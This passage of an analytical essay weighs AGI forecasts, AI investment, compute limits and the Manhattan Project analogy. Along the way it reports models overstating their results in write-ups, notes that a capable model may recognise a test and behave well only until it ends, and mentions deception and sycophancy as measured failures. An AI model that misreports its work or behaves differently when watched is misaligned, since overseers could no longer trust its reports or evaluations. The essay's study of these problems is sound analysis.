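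Forecasts about whole occupations have held up worse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. AI can read many kinds of scan well, but radiologists also decide which scans to take, carry out procedures, and answer to patients and other doctors.

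Driverless cars are the best documented example of AI arriving later than promised. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in a Phoenix suburb in 2020, three years later than Brin had predicted. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but in 2022 it closed the company developing them.

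Scaling up took longer still. *Introducing LEAP* reports that driverless cars made 0.27 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024, when Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) later put Waymo's weekly rides at more than half a million. If the total number of trips has not changed much, Waymo's share is still about 1 per cent. The panel's median expert expects driverless cars to make 20 per cent of trips by the end of 2030, and the general public expects 12 per cent.

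Driverless cars arrived later than promised, as some doubters expected, but the doubters who thought no computer could drive safely in city traffic were wrong. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Yet in November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. The ability builds up quickly, but a company has to release it city by city, under different regulations.

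### What 76 per cent of AI researchers doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, published a survey that sceptics have quoted since. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

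Newspapers and websites changed the survey's question when they reported it. The survey had asked about all current approaches, but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the question to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. TechSpot described it as a question about adding computing power and data to current models. None of these versions includes a date. Someone could think that scaling alone would fail and, without contradiction, expect AGI within five years by another route.

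The 76 per cent may also represent fewer people than the reports imply. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents. Of these, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in companies, and about a fifth were students. They chose which topics to answer. About 55 per cent answered questions on reasoning, 31 per cent on robots and other AI with a physical body, and, according to AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 36 per cent on public perception of AI. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, that would be between about 150 and 260 people. That is still a respectable number, but few of them worked at the companies building the largest models.

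We can't tell from later progress whether they were right, because "current approaches" was already ambiguous. Developers had built most language models by training them to predict text and then adjusting them with human feedback. From late 2024, developers increasingly added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the right answer. The advances of 2025 and 2026 came from combining this kind of training with far more compute, and from letting models use tools and work for hours.

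A respondent who meant "bigger versions of the 2024 models" can say that scale alone was not enough. One who counted reinforcement learning as a current approach has more reason to reconsider. Either can add that AI does not yet match people across nearly all intellectual tasks. So can Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told a news agency that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (reprinted in Fortune, 2025). Because he said "just", almost any result that also needed a new method would be consistent with his claim.

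In a less famous answer that was easier to test, 61.8 per cent of those who answered the survey's questions on reasoning thought that a system would have to be at least half symbolic to reason as well as a human. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and logic, as Lean does. The Riemann proof gives their view some support, because a symbolic program checked every line. But a language model supplied the crucial suggestion, and most of these researchers would probably not have expected that from one in 2025.

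### Money that was supposed to be out of reach

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought a crash programme for AGI, at about $80 billion a year, would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". That was reasonable at the time, because no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, and training GPT-3, the most impressive model of that summer, had cost an estimated $12 million. They also took the lack of investment as evidence that nobody could make a convincing case that AGI was close, since rich technology companies would otherwise be investing far more.

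Private investors worldwide put about $130 billion into AI in 2024, equal to nearly 0.45 per cent of American GDP. At the start of 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year on buildings and equipment, mostly data centres for AI. That is about 2 per cent of American GDP, compared with 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project at its peak. The comparison is rough because some of the money goes abroad and some pays for ordinary computing. In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it joined the stock market, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That amount would pay for a year of the programme that Levin and Maas thought only a few governments could afford.

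Levin and Maas were trying to foresee a large effort, not dismiss one, but they made a mistake about sponsors that sceptics often make. They pictured a sponsor committing a fortune to a distant goal. In practice, companies could spend in stages because each model brought in customers before the next was ready. Revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025 but was still far below spending, so investors are betting on much more growth. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, the spending suggests that well-informed people now see a runway, though those people could be wrong, as DARPA was in 1983.

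Money has bought a great deal of compute, though the growth has slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, counting all the chips sold so far, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch expects that growth to slow as well.

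Power and chips limit how fast companies can build. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, puts Colossus 2 first, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to use 7 per cent of American electricity in 2030. That would take 35 to 40 data centres the size of Colossus 2 running day and night. New power stations and connections to the grid often take years. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory those chips need. A buyer can pay more to get ahead of other customers, but cannot quickly increase the total supply.

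### Can AI do AI research?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive now depend heavily on whether AI can speed up its own development. If models could do the work of AI researchers, developers could run thousands of copies, and trained people would no longer be the scarce resource they were in the Second World War.

Epoch AI tested part of this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. Sol achieved 15 per cent of its gain and Fable only 2 per cent, and both models' write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of invention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis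 and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had answered but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI speeds up its work. In October 2026 it reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Things may have changed within weeks, or AI may help a great deal without yet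 raising the overall pace. The October report deserves more weight for now because it rested on measurements.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved the other way. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario had predicted. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. Until then, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The authors also put the chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence was an estimate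 that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, a point on which Google DeepMind's accounts conflict.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expected a much longer wait when last surveyed, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

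The panel also predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the experts had expected over about eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

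This is a reason to think that 2050 is too late, but it does not show that 2027 is right. The panel's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost. Many of those tasks have no quick test of success, and forecasters have been most accurate, or too cautious, on tasks that have one.

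## How far does the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project hold?

Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, but American officials have called for a national effort to get there first, citing the Manhattan Project as the precedent. Some people use the comparison to predict that AI will advance as fast as the bomb did. Others want the government to organise the work as it did in 1942, and others cite the bomb as a warning. The prediction is reliable only to the extent that the two technologies are similar, but the warning can be useful even if they differ a great deal.

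### Who cites the bomb, and why

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends, first on its list, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also recommends long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority rating for their supplies, similar to the priority Leslie Groves obtained for scarce materials. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to rely on contracts with industry, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo had.

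Energy secretary Chris Wright's comparison was more about speed. In February 2025, outside Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos, he said that the Manhattan Project had come together in two and a half years and called AI "the next Manhattan Project" (Laskey, in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*). Four days later he called for a "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. That day, scientists from nine government laboratories tried the latest commercial AI models at an event with OpenAI and Anthropic.

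In November 2025 President Trump ordered an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", in the words of the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Genesis Mission combines the government's supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research, but it is not a project to build AGI. Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) sets the goal of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order has no budget of its own and depends on funding from Congress, whereas the plan Roosevelt approved in December 1942 had an estimated cost of $500 million.

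Some writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, use the history of the bomb to argue that a dismissed technology can arrive suddenly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction within a day of Ernest Rutherford's "moonshine" speech, and says that this essentially solved the problem of releasing nuclear energy. That overstates Szilard's progress, because he knew of no element that could sustain a chain reaction. Scientists discovered fission five years later and built the first reactor four years after that. The episode is a good reason not to rely on a confident dismissal, but it is weak evidence of how soon the dismissed technology will work.

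### Can the bomb tell us how fast AI will advance?

Wright's two and a half years cover only the last part of the work. Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb, with major government support for only three of them. Applying the six and a half years to AI requires deciding what AI's equivalent of fission was, and the history of the bomb doesn't help with that choice. If it was the neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in the autumn of 2012, AGI was due in the spring of 2019. If it was GPT-3, in mid-2020, AGI is due at the end of 2026. If it was reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which took off in late 2024, AGI is due in 2031.

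Physicists in 1942 also had a theory of the bomb they were building. Their estimates of the critical mass varied widely, but they knew which measurements they needed and how to use the results.

AI developers rely instead on scaling laws, which are trends fitted to the results of earlier training runs. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

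L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. L, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Making N and D each ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute and lowers the loss to 1.81, which is equivalent to a choice among about six.

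A developer can use this formula to plan a training run, but not to work out how low a model's loss must be before it can do original research or manage a company, and such a threshold may not exist. The physicists of 1942 knew roughly how many kilograms of fissile material they needed, but nobody has a comparable figure for AGI.

People who expect rapid progress can reply that theory is often unnecessary. The physicists did not learn from their own theory in time that plutonium would need a new kind of bomb, and penicillin researchers succeeded with very little theory because they could measure each mould's output. AI developers can also measure their models, and forecasters who expected recent trends to continue came close on most of the 2025 tests. This is a good answer to the claim that AI cannot advance quickly until people understand intelligence. But Vannevar Bush could give Roosevelt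 a believable date in 1942 because he had a list of the plants the project still had to build. Nobody can write the equivalent list for AGI, so the Manhattan Project's timetable is no guide to AI's.

### What would count as finished?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the atomic bomb was a sensible goal for a project because it would either explode or not, so everyone could see when the work had succeeded, and because the result affected the war at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because AI's abilities improve unevenly and no single threshold has special importance.

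The commission's own definition leaves unclear when AGI would have been achieved. It describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched an average accountant, lawyer and programmer might meet the first standard but would fall far short of the second. A company with a government contract to build AGI would want to be paid when its system met the first standard, but the government might reasonably refuse to pay until it met the second.

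A sponsor could write a stricter definition, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its panel, or choose a narrower goal. The Genesis Mission chose the narrower goal of doubling the productivity of science, but that is also hard to check. Counting papers isn't enough, since AI can help people write more papers without helping them discover more.

The air force used an atomic bomb three weeks after the first test, but a finished AGI would still have to reach the people who could use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because organisations change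 slowly and some, such as hospitals, have to establish that a system is safe before they rely on it.

Driverless cars support their argument. Chatbots fit it less well, since ChatGPT had perhaps 100 million users within about two months of its launch in November 2022, though many used it only occasionally.

The argument also applies only to effects that depend on wide adoption, and some of AI's effects do not. A model that helped one person make a biological weapon could do great harm, and a laboratory that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for other organisations to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor would deal with misuse mainly by strengthening defences, such as software security, rather than by restricting models. They give good reasons to doubt that AI will suddenly transform the economy, but weaker reasons to dismiss the possibility of sudden danger.

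### Who pays, and who could stop?

Kuiken is right that private companies did much of the work on the bomb. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford. But the government owned the plants, set the deadline and was the only customer. AI companies began without a government order and sell their models to the public. FedScoop's *Energy secretary* reports that Wright himself has argued that the government should "get out of the way" on AI. That policy may be sensible, but it is very different from the Manhattan Project, for which the army took over construction and borrowed thousands of tons of silver from the Treasury.

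The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that political economy separates AI from the bomb. His *Financial Times* column of October 2026 traces AI to the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for it from their own cash, but the race to AGI has since tied it to Wall Street and risky debt. Tooze also cites his colleague Esteban Actis's point that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Actis wrote that stopping the AI boom now would bring down the American economy, so nobody has an incentive to slow it down.

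The figures support at least part of this. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes an estimate that investment in AI infrastructure may average 3.6 per cent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Spending on the bomb peaked at 0.4 per cent. If companies cancelled half of the AI investment in one year, spending would fall by 1.8 per cent of GDP, though foreign chipmakers would bear part of the loss. Falling share prices would then lead households to spend less. The combined drop could easily cause a recession, though "bring down" is probably too strong. A gradual slowdown would do less damage, and a ban on training more powerful models would still let companies sell the ones they have.

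Government projects are hard to stop too. American scientists built the bomb largely out of fear that Germany would build one first, but the work continued after Germany surrendered. Ord reports that Szilard tried to argue against using the bomb to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard recalled Byrnes replying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Tooze has found a difference in how much stopping would cost, but some people behind the bomb also felt they had spent too much to stop.

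### Secrets, spies and public release

The Manhattan Project's managers hid whole towns but still failed to keep their secrets. A summary of the MAUD report reached the Soviet Union in September 1941, about when American scientists first saw the British results, and one Soviet official later said that spies had supplied 10,000 typed pages in total. Ord writes that the spying is often thought to have saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Secrecy also gave some information away. Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of well-known scientists had disappeared from the journals. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a report on the project, then deleted a sentence about reactor poisoning from the second release. Poisoning had stopped the first reactor at Hanford, and Soviet readers learned that the problem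 mattered by comparing the two versions.

One of the Manhattan Project's most valuable secrets was that a bomb would work. A government that knows this can spend heavily without fearing that the money will be wasted, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima. AI companies reveal the same kind of information whenever they release a model, since competitors can see what is possible and try to match it.

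The two technologies also differ in what a thief gains. The Soviet Union had stolen detailed designs for the plutonium bomb by October 1945, but it still needed reactors and uranium, and it did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

The public can use AI models but was never given access to nuclear bombs, which the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, considers an important limit of the comparison. A nuclear missile can kill huge numbers of people in half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, when people misuse it. She does see a useful parallel between an American president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and the heads of a few AI companies, whose decisions could eventually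 harm millions of people. The parallel is loose, since company heads answer to boards, courts and customers, but a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them.

### A warning that survives the differences

Ord published his history of the bomb as a source of lessons for AI, but warned readers not to expect events to repeat themselves. In 2022 he noted that the world was not on the brink of total war, that AI is not itself a weapon, and that companies would probably do more of the work than governments. He described his history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land". He also hoped that AI would escape the arms-race dynamic of the 1940s, but two years later the commission's first recommendation was to race.

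*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison, including that AI has many uses, that it consists mostly of software that inspectors would struggle to find, and that no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of its danger. She argues that the comparison can still be useful despite these differences, because scholars can learn from a policy that failed, or from one that would fail if applied to AI.

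Her example of a failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled the world's uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Whoever was behind in AI would probably see a proposal to freeze the current ranking in the same way.

Hatz is right about warnings, though her sample favours her conclusion. She left out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and people who think the comparison is worthless have little reason to study such a case. Her argument also does not support using the bomb to forecast how quickly AI will advance, because that use does depend on how similar the two are.

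In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, so the Americans were racing against an all-out German effort that did not exist, as an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) points out. Ord finds it puzzling how little the Allies did to find out. This history is a direct warning for the commission's proposal. Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume China may surprise it at any time and should not count on intelligence agencies for warning, which is much the same way the Americans reasoned about Germany.

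In 1942 it was defensible to assume the worst about Germany's progress, because a German monopoly on the atomic bomb would have been disastrous. A competitor's progress is easier to follow today. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of its leading model in January 2025, so Americans could test it themselves. Before a government spends heavily on a race, it should at least check that its rival is competing.

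Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), object that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke the rivals it was meant to beat. The United States could hide Los Alamos in the desert, but satellites can see a giant data centre, and a rival that feared permanent defeat might sabotage it. They expect this threat to deter any country from trying to dominate the world with AI, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument is persuasive that such a project would be noticed and opposed, but less convincing that the threat of sabotage would keep the situation stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a government would have to guess how close its rival was to an AI system that gave it a decisive advantage, and might strike too early or too late.

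The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why people keep working on a technology they think could destroy civilisation, and looks for answers in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. One is fear of a rival. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because its radiation would kill many civilians, but they thought the best response to a German bomb would be a British one. Another is the belief that the weapon is coming anyway. James Chadwick decided in the spring of 1941 that the bomb was inevitable, began taking sleeping pills, and was still taking them 28 years later. People may also understand a danger without quite believing in it, as Tallarita admits he does with AI.

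He concludes that if superintelligent AI is possible, people will very probably build it, for some of the same reasons. His account of the motives is convincing, but the history gives less support to inevitability. All five major powers looked into the bomb during the war, but only the United States finished one, and its programme barely moved for the first three years. Physicists were bound to learn that a chain reaction was possible, but building a bomb by 1945 depended on a few governments' decisions. Individuals could also decide differently, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, though hardly anyone followed him.

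### Could a crash programme make AI safe?

Some people want a crash programme for safety instead. In *Politico* in 2023, the economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Crash programmes tend to work when researchers already have a sound method and can tell whether it has succeeded, so one for safety would have the best chance on problems that meet those conditions.

Parts of AI safety meet the second condition. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Because each failure had a score, the agents could try a method, measure the result and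 keep what worked. More money would buy more agents and attempts.

Research without a score is harder for models. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which one in each pair experts had preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Someone choosing at random would do as well as that model about 4 per cent of the time, so even the best result is only weak evidence that models can judge such work. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. The human figure suggests that experts would often disagree with one another about which research is worth doing.

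A crash programme would produce far more proposals than anyone could try, so it would depend heavily on this kind of judgement. Suppose agents write 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work, and reviewers sort them into good and bad. The table shows what the reviewers would keep.

| Proposals judged correctly | Good ones kept | Bad ones kept | Good share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 of 10 | 396 of 990 | 1.5% |
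| 77% | about 8 | about 228 | 3% |
| 99% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |

Doubling the budget for proposals would double every number in the middle two columns but would not change the last column, which only a better test would improve.

The Manhattan Project could skip a full test when its theory was good enough. The army dropped the uranium bomb without having exploded one before, because physicists understood the gun design well. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Nobody could test that safely, so his colleagues relied on theory and calculated that such a reaction would lose energy faster than it released it and would die out.

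Penicillin researchers, by contrast, had a quick test but little theory. Safety researchers currently have neither a quick test nor much theory for AI systems more capable than the people checking them. A low score for deception shows only that a model did not deceive anyone in the situations researchers tried, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Success with small models also does not show that the same methods will work on much larger ones.

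Waiting until AGI is close to start a crash programme for safety would also be risky, because a leading laboratory that stopped to work on safety might have only months before rivals caught up. Ord estimates from the record of atomic spying that rivals would learn a laboratory's key ideas within two months to two years of a breakthrough, even if its security matched that of Los Alamos. Ord therefore wants safety research to proceed alongside other AI research.

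Extra money spent now would probably do the most good if much of it went into better tests. James Chadwick's measurements of the fission cross section at Liverpool cost very little compared with the plants at Oak Ridge, but they helped show how much uranium-235 a bomb would need.
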